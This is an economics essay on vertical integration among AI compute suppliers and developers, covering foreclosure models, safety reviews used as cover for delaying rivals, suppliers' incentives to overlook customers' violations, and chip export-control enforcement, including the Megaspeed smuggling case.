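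A company that makes some of an input itself has an advantage over rivals that buy all of it when the market price rises. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman considered such a company. If it makes 80% of its supply and buys the rest, a $10 price increase directly adds only $2 to its average cost, while those rivals pay the full $10. The company might buy more than it needs in order to push the price up, though it would have to pay for the extra units. A cloud company that designs some of its own chips and competes with its customers to buy others is in roughly this position.

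Salop and Scheffman acknowledged that their models left out rivals' countermeasures. They also found that the effect on overall welfare could be positive or negative, because production might move from a high-cost company to a low-cost one. The small competitors they modeled don't much resemble OpenAI or Anthropic, which set their own prices and negotiate supply contracts worth billions.

Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, studied a market in which several suppliers sell the same input and competition keeps its price low. One supplier then merges with a customer and stops selling to everyone else. The remaining suppliers face less competition and raise their prices, so independent customers can still buy the input but pay more for it. If Google stopped renting chips to other developers, for example, Amazon and Microsoft might be able to charge Anthropic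 more.

Hart and Tirole objected that the merged company would not keep refusing to supply rivals. Once Amazon had raised its price, Google could undercut Amazon slightly and win a profitable customer, as long as the rent exceeded what Google would lose on its own models. Riordan describes several ways the refusal could hold. The merged company might want a reputation for never supplying rivals, or it might make its product incompatible with theirs. The temptation to undercut is also weaker when the suppliers' products differ, because a small price cut then attracts fewer customers.

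Independent customers can respond too. Some may enter the supply business, as Anthropic is partly doing through Anthropic Direct. Riordan also describes a model by Chen in which the customer signs a contract with the merged company at an inflated price. The merged company then competes less aggressively for the customer's buyers, because it loses some of the contract's profit with each buyer it takes. Both companies gain, and the final customers pay more. A developer that rents compute from a competitor may therefore have less to fear from that competitor than a developer that rents elsewhere.

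In an FTC working paper, Coate and Kleit accepted the theory of raising rivals' costs but thought its practical uses "extremely limited". They examined two well-known cases and found that the facts of each did not meet the theory's requirements. The evidence from petrol stations is better. Riordan cites research by Gilbert and Hastings, who found that an integrated refiner charged higher wholesale prices in cities where it competed more with independent stations. Riordan considered the case incomplete without evidence that other refiners had run out of capacity or raised their prices too.

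### What integration saves

Combining supply and development can also make a product cheaper. In the compute example, suppose there is only one developer, and it and the supplier each set the price that maximises their own profit. The supplier charges $90 for compute. The developer adds a markup and sells 30 units of the service at $120, and together they earn $2,700. If they merged, they would sell 60 units at $90 and earn $3,600. Economists call the two markups double marginalisation, and removing one of them benefits both the companies and their customers.

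The companies could get the same result without a merger if the developer paid a fixed fee and then bought each unit of compute at cost. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google and Amazon already have some of this effect, since it pays nothing extra to use more of the compute it has promised to buy. A full merger would therefore save less than the example suggests. Hart and Tirole mention that a merger could also make a company more willing to invest in an input for a particular customer, since that customer could not later force the price down.

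Studies of other industries show that integration can lower prices, but it sometimes also harms competitors. Hortaçsu and Syverson found that concrete was usually cheaper and sold in larger quantities in places where more cement makers owned concrete plants. Riordan reports that cable operators that owned channels sold more subscriptions but were less likely to carry some competing channels. Viewers may have gained from lower markups while rival programmers lost access to those viewers.

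Results from theoretical work on AI are similarly mixed, though they concern a different part of the supply chain. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a merger between a developer and a company that adapts the developer's model for users. The merger removes the licence fee between them but commits the second company to the developer's model, even if a competitor's is cheaper to adapt. Customers gain when experience with a model greatly reduces the cost of adapting it further, and can lose when that experience saves little.

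### Today's customer and tomorrow's market

A supplier may also refuse to serve a rival because it worries that helping the rival now will create more competition later. *Dynamic Vertical Foreclosure* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2019) showed that this can happen even when serving the rival would be more profitable this year. In the paper's model, an integrated company supplies an input and uses it to make its own product. A more efficient maker of the product can enter in the first year, and a more efficient supplier of the input can enter in the second.

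Suppose the integrated company earns $8 million a year when it has no rivals. It earns $10 million if one efficient rival enters, because the rival has to trade with the company and gives up part of its efficiency advantage through the price. If rivals enter at both stages, they can trade with each other, and the company earns only $3 million.

If the integrated company serves the new product maker, it earns $10 million in the first year and $3 million in the second, a total of $13 million. If it refuses, it earns only $8 million in the first year, but the product maker may not survive. In that case, the new supplier will have no customer except the integrated company, which will earn $10 million in the second year, for a total of $18 million. If the new supplier decides that the market is no longer worth entering, the total is $16 million. Both totals exceed $13 million, so refusal is the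 better choice even though it costs $2 million in the first year. Fumagalli and Motta thus find that the motive to refuse is stronger when the new supplier will enter regardless.

The argument works only if the product maker needs its first-year profits to cover the cost of entering. Frontier developers have raised money from investors while operating at a loss, and Anthropic listed its shares soon after reporting an operating loss, so a bad year would not necessarily drive one out. Fumagalli and Motta also note that the integrated company would rather serve its rival if a long-term contract could give it enough of the rival's future gains.

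Fumagalli and Motta first assumed that the two newcomers were separate companies. When they let each newcomer enter at both stages, they found the newcomers harder to exclude, because each one took into account that its supply business and its product would help each other. Anthropic may have entered at both stages, since it develops models and already appears in Synergy's ranking of cloud suppliers.

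### Can the supplier do it, and would it pay?

A supplier can profit from harming a rival only if it is able to harm it, which depends on whether the rival can find other capacity in time and at a price it can afford. As Fumagalli and Motta describe the Chicago argument, the owner of an essential input may be able to exclude its rivals but would rarely have the incentive.

Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, were fairly optimistic about this. They noted that specialist providers such as CoreWeave were growing and that many developers used several clouds so they could move work between them. OpenAI had been closely tied to Microsoft, but it made a deal with Oracle and an $11.9 billion deal with CoreWeave. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though Meyers and Bourreau were responsible for its conclusions.

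Their report dates from July 2025, and the largest developers now need far more capacity. By Synergy's estimates, Oracle and CoreWeave together earned about $10 billion from cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That was less than twice what Anthropic had spent on compute in the previous quarter, so the two companies would have struggled to take on all of Anthropic's work at short notice. Losing only one of its four integrated suppliers would be less serious. Anthropic's costly purchases of short-term capacity suggest that a rich developer can replace a supplier but may have to pay heavily.

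If the rival cannot easily replace the capacity, the supplier's incentive depends on what it would gain and lose by cutting the rival off. Ignoring contracts and shareholdings for now, cutting it off pays when:

**R × d × m > S × (1 − r)**

On the left, R is the revenue the rival loses, d is the share of that revenue that moves to the supplier's own models, and m is the supplier's profit margin on those models. On the right, S is the profit the supplier was making on the rival's capacity, and r is the share of that profit the supplier recovers by renting the capacity to someone else.

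Suppose a supplier makes $500 million a month by renting capacity to a rival developer. Without that capacity the rival would lose $2 billion a month in revenue. Of this, 5% would go to the supplier's own models, on which it earns a margin of 60%. The supplier's gain would be:

$2 billion × 0.05 × 0.60 = $60 million a month

If other tenants take over the capacity and the supplier recovers 90% of its rental profit, it loses $50 million a month in rental profit but comes out $10 million ahead overall. If it recovers half, it loses $250 million and ends up $190 million behind. It breaks even at 88%, when it loses $60 million in rental profit and gains the same amount from its models.

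A supplier therefore loses little revenue by cutting off a rival when compute is scarce, because other developers are waiting for capacity and it can quickly find a new tenant. When data centres have spare room, the rival's machines may stand idle and the supplier loses most of the rent. The prospect of resale already influences the industry's decisions. It reassured one of the investors in the FTC's study, and SpaceX has said that it could resell the capacity it rents to Anthropic.

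If the shortage is severe enough, a new tenant may pay more than the old one, and r will exceed 100%. The supplier would then profit from replacing its rival even if none of the rival's customers switched to the supplier's own models. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the supplier wanted to weaken a competitor or only to charge more rent.

The result also depends on the share of customers who choose the supplier's own models. The table varies this share and keeps the other figures from the example.

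| Share of lost revenue moving to the supplier's models | Monthly gain on its models | Net result if it recovers 90% of the rental profit | Net result if it recovers 50% | Break-even recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $24 million | −$26 million | −$226 million | 95.2% |
| 5% | $60 million | +$10 million | −$190 million | 88% |
| 10% | $120 million | +$70 million | −$130 million | 76% |
| 20% | $240 million | +$190 million | −$10 million | 52% |
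| 30% | $360 million | +$310 million | +$110 million | 28% |

A supplier whose models few people want has little to gain, because most of the rival's customers will go to other developers. If only 2% of them switched to the supplier, it would need to recover more than 95% of its rental profit to come out ahead. A supplier with one of the most popular models could gain even if it lost half its rental profit. If about 42% of the rival's customers switched to it, the extra income from its models would cover the loss of the whole $500 million in rental profit.

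The supplier also needs chips to serve the customers it wins, and it cannot rent those chips to a new tenant. This makes little difference at 5%, but at 30% a supplier with no spare capacity might have to keep about 30% of the rival's machines for itself, so it could not also recover 90% of the old rent. If it recovered 70%, it would still have a net gain of $210 million.

The formula assumes a complete cut-off, but a supplier could instead delay or degrade the service and keep much of the rent. It also leaves out any damages for breach of contract and the business the supplier might lose if other customers stopped trusting it. Rey and Tirole use such a loss of trust to explain why AT&T decided in 1995 to separate from its equipment-making business. Regional telephone companies, which were major buyers of that equipment, were about to compete with AT&T in telecommunications. They might have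 turned to other manufacturers for fear that AT&T would favour its own network.

A supplier that owns part of its rival also loses money when the rival does. If the developer in the example would have kept 40% of its lost revenue as profit, it would be $800 million a month worse off. A supplier with a 13.4% stake, the size of Google's in Anthropic, would bear about $107 million of that, turning its $10 million gain at 90% recovery into a loss of about $97 million. SpaceX has no known stake, so it would have no such loss.

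## How delay, refusal and strictness can pass as safety

A supplier that cuts off a rival loses that rival's payments, and everyone can see what it has done. It may do better to keep the rival as a customer and harm it through delay, lower quality or stricter conditions instead of a higher price. Economists call this non-price discrimination, and those who study regulated networks, such as telephone systems, also call it sabotage.

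When a regulator limits the price that a dominant telecommunications company can charge rivals for access to its network, the company may make access worse in other ways. The limit removes much of the profit from selling access, so the company loses little if a rival buys less, and it still gains whenever one of the rival's customers switches to its own service. *Vertical Integration as a Source of Hold-up* (Allain, Chambolle and Rey, 2015) cites work on this concern by Economides (1998) and by Beard, Kaserman and Mayo (2001).

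Nobody regulates the price of AI compute, but long contracts may have an effect similar to price regulation. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon, for example, would continue if the service got slower. A supplier that let its service slow down would risk losing the next contract, and it might breach the current one if service fell below an agreed standard. But a pause for a safety review might not be a breach if the contract allows such reviews.

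### When a customer cannot trust its supplier

A rival can suffer even if it never receives poor service. Allain and colleagues model two suppliers and two competing customers. Each customer must invest before it chooses a supplier, and no contract can guarantee the quality of the service. If both suppliers are independent, competition makes them offer good service at cost, and the customers keep the whole return on their investments.

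One supplier then merges with one of the customers. The merged company gains by giving the other customer poor service, and that customer knows it. The remaining supplier can therefore charge that customer more, as in the model by Ordover and colleagues. This is a hold-up, in which a company makes an investment it cannot undo and a trading partner then takes part of the return.

Suppose an independent developer would earn $100 million with good service and $60 million with poor service, and the integrated supplier would gain $15 million from the developer's difficulties. The integrated supplier would pay the developer up to $15 million to accept its poor service, which would leave the developer with $75 million. The other supplier, which offers good service, can therefore charge $25 million above cost and still win the contract. If the developer's investment costs $80 million, it will not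 invest, because it would earn only $75 million from either supplier.

Oddly, the problem is worse when the integrated supplier has less to gain. If its gain were $30 million, it could offer the developer more, so the other supplier could charge only $10 million above cost. If its gain were above $40 million, it would win the contract by paying the developer enough to make up for the poor service.

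Allain and colleagues illustrate the argument with the 2008 merger of TomTom, the leading maker of portable navigation devices, and Tele Atlas, one of the two main suppliers of digital maps in Europe and North America. Other device makers told the European Commission that the merged company might give them worse maps or delay updates. They also feared that this would strengthen Navteq, the only alternative. These were competitors' predictions and do not show that TomTom later did any of it.

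A minority stake can cause a larger hold-up than full ownership. If the supplier in the example owned 13.4% of the competing developer, it would receive about $2 million of the $15 million gain. It could then offer the independent developer only $62 million, and the other supplier could charge $38 million above cost. In AI, this would mean higher prices from companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave. The independent developer could merge with a supplier, but where developers outnumber suppliers, some developers will have none to merge with.

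An integrated supplier can also lose business because customers distrust it, as in the AT&T case. General Motors gave this as a reason for spinning off its parts subsidiary, Delphi, in 1999.

### How much worse the service would be

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) tries to calculate how much a supplier would degrade its rivals' service. It considers a company that sells access to an AI model and also sells its own application. Rivals build competing applications on the same AI model, and the company can give them slower responses, lower usage limits or fewer features. Worse service for rivals brings customers to the company's own application, but some rivals leave and stop paying for access. Companies that rent out chips are one step away in the supply chain, but they face the same trade-off.

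Besanson measures quality from 0 to 1. The gap between the quality the supplier gives itself and the quality it gives its rivals is:

**Gap = [α × m × S × (1 − S + s) − p × ρ × η ÷ q] ÷ γ**

The first part of the bracket is the gain from discriminating. Here α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the supplier's service, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. The second part is the access revenue the supplier gives up. It depends on the access price p, the quality q that rivals receive, the probability ρ that a rival enters the market, and η, the percentage by which ρ changes when quality changes by 1%. The cost of providing quality is γ. The supplier discriminates if the first part is larger than the second.

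The appendix derives the supplier's own quality and its rivals' quality separately, and subtracting one from the other gives the printed formula. The main text and the appendix both conclude that more rivals usually mean more discrimination, but one calls the underlying effect negative and the other calls it positive. The appendix adds that the effect could be either.

The table applies the appendix's equations to an invented case in which the supplier has 40% of the market and two rivals have 20% each. It holds these shares fixed, as Besanson does. In the first row, α is 0.8, m is 0.5, p is 0.1, ρ is 0.8, η is 0.5 and γ is 0.096.

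| Case | Supplier's own quality | Rivals' quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Access price doubles | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Rivals become twice as responsive to quality | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

A higher margin widens the gap because each customer who abandons a rival is worth more to the supplier. The gap narrows when the access price is higher, because the supplier loses more if a rival leaves, and when rivals can leave easily, because they will not put up with poor service for long.

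AI developers often use several clouds, as the consultancy Copenhagen Economics (2025) reports, but moving large systems between them takes time. FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after the two announced their partnership. Some chips also need their own software, so a developer may have to rewrite part of its code before moving.

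Besanson's model has only one supplier, and Besanson acknowledges that a market with several suppliers needs a different model. Many of the inputs to Besanson's model, including α, η and γ, are judgements, and as of April 2026 no public data systematically measured the quality gap.

A more basic problem is that the formula cannot produce some of the estimates for individual companies. Besanson reports a gap of 0.27 for Google, but the published inputs give at most about 0.05, whatever Google's market share. If the appendix's equations also determine the rivals' quality, rivals get about 0.19 and Google at most 0.08, so Google would not discriminate against them at all. The reported gap of 0.20 for OpenAI also exceeds the formula's maximum of 0.15. The model is useful for showing which conditions make discrimination more tempting, but its ranking of companies is not reliable.

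### Keeping the best for selected customers

A supplier can also offer everyone the same service on its ordinary product and reserve a better product for a few. Besanson's example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 to about a dozen partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Other customers could buy Claude Opus 4.7, which was weaker at cybersecurity. In the model, the supplier gains more from this restriction when the difference in capability is larger and when it excludes more customers. Its advantage lasts until it releases the better product to other customers.

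The restriction may still be good for society if the product is dangerous and limiting access prevents enough harm. Besanson would presume a restriction legitimate if the supplier publishes its reasons in advance, admits everyone with a comparable need, including competitors, and says what would have to happen before a wider release. Besanson judged that Anthropic met these conditions, partly because Google and Microsoft were among the partners.

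These conditions would expose a supplier that kept out only its competitors, but they do not establish how dangerous the product is. A supplier could publish a plausible reason, admit a few large competitors and set a release condition that takes a year to meet. Smaller developers would still be kept out during that year, even if the danger turned out to be slight. A compute provider could similarly rent its newest chips only to developers that met a security standard its own laboratory already met.

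### Four ways to tilt a safety check

Review thresholds are the least conspicuous way for a supplier to hold back rivals in the name of safety. Suppose a supplier reviews every training run larger than the largest it has carried out itself. The rule doesn't single out any company, but it covers any rival that tries to get ahead with a larger run and none of the supplier's existing models. An honest supplier might choose the same threshold because it has no experience with larger runs. A supplier could also set a lower threshold for customers it considers risky, and it may have defined that category itself.

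Slow reviews do more immediate damage. If a supplier puts a two-week hold on a training run that uses 100,000 chips, and each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the idle capacity costs:

**100,000 chips × 336 hours × $2.50 = $84 million**

A developer that has reserved the chips pays this while it waits. The sum is about 1.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so a large developer could survive it. The delay to the product may cost more. If the new model would have brought in $10 million a day, the developer loses or postpones another $140 million in revenue. The supplier gives up almost nothing because it still collects its rent. By the earlier profitability test, the hold could therefore be profitable even if very few of the rival's customers switched.

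Requests for information can lengthen a review without anyone deciding to delay it. If each round of questions takes three working days, five rounds take three weeks. The supplier might ask a rival for complete training records but accept a short summary from an affiliate, a company it owns wholly or in part. The rival must then either take engineers off other work and give a competitor details it would rather keep private, or refuse and risk looking as though it is hiding something.

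Finally, a supplier can exempt its own models by applying a rule only to "customers", the loophole that Heim and colleagues wanted to close. This exemption is reasonable for identity checks, because a company already knows who its employees are. It makes much less sense for checks on what a model can do, because a dangerous model is no safer when the data centre's owner trained it. Competitors have made a similar complaint about Apple's rule on tracking iPhone users.

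An exemption for its own models also gives the supplier less reason to keep the review short. If those models had to go through the same two-week review, every unnecessary question would delay its own products too. Even without a formal exemption, a supplier could reduce its own delay by showing its team the requirements months in advance or letting that team certify itself.

### Why bias is hard to prove

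Suppose a supplier reviews 20 training runs by rivals and puts four on hold, then reviews 20 by affiliates and puts two on hold. Rivals' runs are held at twice the rate, but with only six holds in total, the difference could easily be due to chance rather than bias.

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, measures this. Given six holds, it calculates how often a random division between the two groups would be at least as uneven as four to two. That would happen about 66% of the time, a p-value of 0.66. Researchers commonly treat a result as statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With two holds among the affiliates, the supplier would have to hold nine of the rivals' 20 runs to reach that level.

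Forty reviews are too few to reveal much, so a p-value of 0.66 does not rule out bias by the supplier. If the true rates were 20% and 10%, an investigator would need roughly 200 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a single supplier might take many years to carry out that many reviews, and the early victims might have gone out of business by then.

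Compensation is also a weaker deterrent when unfair holds are hard to prove. Allain and colleagues find that an integrated supplier will degrade its service if the chance of detection, multiplied by the most it can be made to pay, is less than its gain. If a court would recognise one unfair hold in ten and award the developer $84 million, the supplier would expect to pay $8.4 million per unfair hold and would profit from any that gained it more than that. Some legal rules reduce the expected payment further by compensating a customer only for money it spent in reliance on the contract, not for lost profits.

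Even internal documents may not reveal why a cloud company gave a customer lower priority. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) cites the FTC's study as showing that one large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a large AI partner. The documents FTC staff quoted show how startups could end up short of capacity. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs. In 2023, a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of capacity but "can't commit to long term deals."

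The startups were worse off whatever the motive, but a supplier with no stake in any developer might also have preferred a large customer with a long contract. FTC staff said that the partners' needs may at times have left too little capacity for others, and that it was unclear whether the company's position had since changed. No safety check was involved, so the supplier could not cite one as the reason.

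Besanson describes a similar uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6. Before Anthropic released its successor, developers complained that the model had got worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a capacity shortage, a change in customers' requests or an unreliable benchmark could have caused the same complaints, and treats deliberate degradation as a hypothesis to test.

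### When rivals really are riskier

A supplier accused of bias can reply that its rivals' training runs were more dangerous, and it may well be right. A rival may be building a larger model, have weaker security or refuse to explain where its money comes from. The supplier may also know more about an affiliate's safety work and so need to ask fewer questions, although familiarity can make a reviewer too trusting.

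The same rule can produce the unequal figures in the example. Suppose that 12 of the rivals' 20 runs were of record size, compared with six of the affiliates' 20. If the supplier held one in three record-size runs and no others, it would hold four runs by rivals and two by affiliates. The totals alone would suggest bias, even though the supplier held the same share of record-size runs from each group.

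An investigator should therefore compare similar cases, but must be careful about what counts as similar. If the supplier chose the size threshold to catch its rivals, comparing runs on either side of it will hide the bias. The investigator also needs to know when the supplier adopted the threshold, what evidence it had at the time and whether it applied the threshold to its own models.

For ordinary AI services, Besanson proposes sending identical requests through the supplier's own application and through the access it sells to others. An auditor would repeat this over several months and allow for differences such as region, price and volume. An auditor can't order a second frontier training run just to see how the supplier treats it, but independent reviewers could judge the original files with the companies' names removed. The supplier's explanation becomes more credible if the reviewers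 would have stopped the same runs, and much less credible if they would have let the rivals' runs continue.

An investigator can also compare how often the supplier's holds uncovered a real problem. If half its holds on affiliates did, but only a tenth of its holds on rivals, the supplier probably needed less suspicion to hold a rival. These averages can mislead, because the affiliates' cases may have been unusually clear. The investigator would need to look at the borderline cases, where the supplier could reasonably have decided either way.

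Dates may help too, especially if they show whether the supplier's reviewers ever delayed its own launches. A series of holds shortly before rivals' product launches would look suspicious but reveal less, because developers often finish their largest training runs at about that time, so a careful supplier would also have the most to check then.

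## When a supplier gains by overlooking a customer's risks

A supplier might gain from delaying the training run of a customer that is also its rival, and a short delay leaves the contract in place. But it could lose a lot by reporting that customer for a serious violation, because a regulator may then stop the customer's work. The supplier would lose the rent and, if it owns shares in the customer, part of their value. This gives it a reason for under-enforcement, which means overlooking a customer's violations because it profits from that customer.

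### What silence is worth

If money is all that matters to a supplier, it will act on a violation only when:

**p × (F + L) > N + e × V**

On the left, p is the chance that someone discovers the supplier knew and kept quiet, F is the fine it would then pay, and L is the profit it would lose from damage to its reputation. On the right, N is the rental profit it loses by acting, after finding other tenants for the machines, e is its ownership share in the customer, and V is the fall in the customer's value.

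The supplier in the earlier example makes a profit of $500 million a month by renting capacity to a developer. Suppose it finds a violation that would lead to a six-month suspension. If other tenants replace 90% of the rental profit, it would lose $50 million a month, or $300 million in total. It also owns 13.4% of the developer, whose value would fall by $10 billion, so it would lose another $1.34 billion. Reporting the violation would therefore cost it $1.64 billion. If a failure to report has a 20% chance of being discovered, the fine and the damage to its reputation would together have to exceed $8.2 billion for reporting to be the more profitable choice.

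| Supplier's position | Cost of acting | Fine and reputational loss needed if discovery is 20% likely | The same if discovery is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake, replaces 90% of rental profit | $0.30 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.38 billion |
| No stake, replaces 50% | $1.50 billion | $7.5 billion | $1.88 billion |
| 13.4% stake, replaces 90% | $1.64 billion | $8.2 billion | $2.05 billion |
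| 13.4% stake, replaces 50% | $2.84 billion | $14.2 billion | $3.55 billion |

The formula assumes that the supplier keeps the customer even if its silence is discovered. If discovery would also stop the customer, silence saves the $1.64 billion only when nobody finds out, and the $8.2 billion falls to about $6.6 billion, which is still a very large penalty for failing to file a report.

When chips are scarce, a supplier has less reason to overlook a customer's risks, because it can quickly rent the machines to someone else. For the same reason, it loses less revenue by cutting off a rival. A regulator should therefore worry more about suppliers being too harsh when capacity is scarce, and more about them being too lenient when data centres have spare capacity.

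### Harsh with one customer, lenient with another

A supplier that competes with its customer can also gain by cutting it off. In the earlier example, doing so earned the supplier's own models an extra $60 million a month, or $360 million over six months. If the supplier had no stake in the developer and could replace 90% of its rental profit, it would come out $60 million ahead by stopping the developer, even if it faced no penalty for staying silent, so it might act on weak evidence. With a 13.4% stake, the same supplier would lose $1.28 billion by stopping the developer and might ignore strong evidence.

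Neither of these biases depends on how dangerous the customer's work is, so they don't cancel out to produce a fair result. A supplier could also be too strict and too lenient with the same customer. Questions about paperwork can slow a rival while it keeps paying, but a finding that its model is dangerous could end the contract, so the supplier may pursue a minor violation and ignore a serious one.

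Dependence can weaken competition as well as enforcement. Jing suggests that SpaceX might avoid competing head-to-head with Anthropic to protect the rent Anthropic pays it. Jing also thinks the arrangement could give SpaceX leverage over Anthropic, and it's hard to predict which effect would be larger.

The problem is worse when two companies check each other. Suppose Google had to check Anthropic's training runs on its cloud, and Anthropic had to test Google's Gemini models. Each would gain $20 million by reporting the other's violation and lose $100 million if its own were reported. If every report provokes one in return, each company ends up $80 million worse off than if both had kept quiet. Both can end up keeping quiet without discussing it, as long as they expect to keep checking each other and can tell who made a report.

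Economists have studied the same logic in pricing. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, showed that companies that compete in several markets can sometimes sustain higher prices, because each can retaliate in all of them. In their model, this contact makes no difference if the companies and markets are identical. Evans and Kessides (1994) found that American air fares were higher on routes whose airlines also competed with each other on many other routes. Airlines do not inspect one another for safety, so this supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how strong it would be among AI companies.

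### Auditors paid by the polluter

The best evidence on under-enforcement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

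They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
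- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which would be unlikely if the auditors had reported honestly.

The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both the old and new arrangements during the same period, and they became more truthful only at factories under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution correctly and had been choosing not to report it accurately. The factories cut their emissions in response by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The largest cuts came from the worst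 polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator.

Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The experiment also relied on measurements that someone else could repeat a few weeks later. An inspector could recount a cloud customer's chips, but would find it much harder to repeat a supplier's judgement that a training run looked suspicious. But if auditors would lie to keep a modest fee, a supplier might be even more tempted to lie to keep a contract worth billions.

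### Ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched before Standard & Poor's (S&P), and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched in 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

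*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) measured how far a leading rating agency departed from its own standards across 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds divided into slices. Investors in the safest slice are paid first, and it usually received the top rating, AAA. The agency used a statistical model to calculate how large this slice could be, but often allowed a larger one. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs with AAA ratings met only the agency's standard for AA, a lower grade. CDOs whose AAA slices exceeded the model's limit by more later suffered more severe downgrades.

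Issuers paid for all of these ratings, so Griffin and Tang's figures alone can't separate the effect of the fee from that of honest optimism during a boom. The S&P switch is better evidence about the fee. Efing and Hau (2015) also found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. This is worrying for compute, where a single developer may account for much of a supplier's revenue.

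Competition among credit rating agencies did not solve the problem. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings issued by Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting defaults. An AI developer that can easily change suppliers is better protected from a hostile one, but it can also move to whichever supplier examines its risks least.

### What a chip seller must find out

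Export controls already require American chip companies to refuse some profitable sales, so they offer a real-world test of how a supplier treats risky customers. Under long-standing guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a seller can generally rely on what a customer tells it unless there are "red flags", which it must resolve before shipping. The red flags BIS published for advanced AI chips in May 2025 included customers that could not show that their data centre had the power and cooling to run the chips.

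BIS can also settle the matter by putting a customer on the Entity List or by notifying the seller, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Otherwise, the seller has to decide how suspicious to be.

The rules also apply to resellers, but selling through them makes diligence harder. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, which sell complete machines to data centres or other dealers. Each company may know only the next buyer in the chain. Nvidia then depends on the diligence of companies that also earn money from the sale.

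The expected fine for an export violation can be less than the profit from the sale. For a large sale, the maximum civil fine under the Export Control Reform Act is twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a seller makes $60 of profit on a $100 sale and has no other buyer. The sale is profitable on average if the chance of being caught and fined the full $200 is below 30%. Criminal charges or a ban on exporting could cost much more. A seller with other lawful buyers waiting also loses little by refusing a doubtful one.

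Smugglers have certainly taken Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of the chips. The total number smuggled is much less certain. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In November, the Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department that seventeen people had faced charges in six smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration. These charges, which are not convictions, involve chips allegedly worth billions of dollars.

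### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The joint statement concerned Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of the criminal investigation.

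The case became a public scandal in November 2026, when *The New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China. The two are not related. *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) notes that Beijing denies the spying allegation. Jensen Huang apologised for being unfaithful to his wife and resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated him eleven days later (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). President Trump had called for his return and said that the government had no evidence he had broken the law. Trump also urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into export compliance.

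Prosecutors allege that Megaspeed was part of a smuggling operation. On 8 December, the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026) announced that Shuwei "Sam" Shao had been charged with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) adds that Shao allegedly financed the purchases and used his own companies to hide whom the orders were for. Prosecutors had charged others in the same case in March, including Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who is awaiting trial, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang. They describe Chang and Shao as fugitives. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

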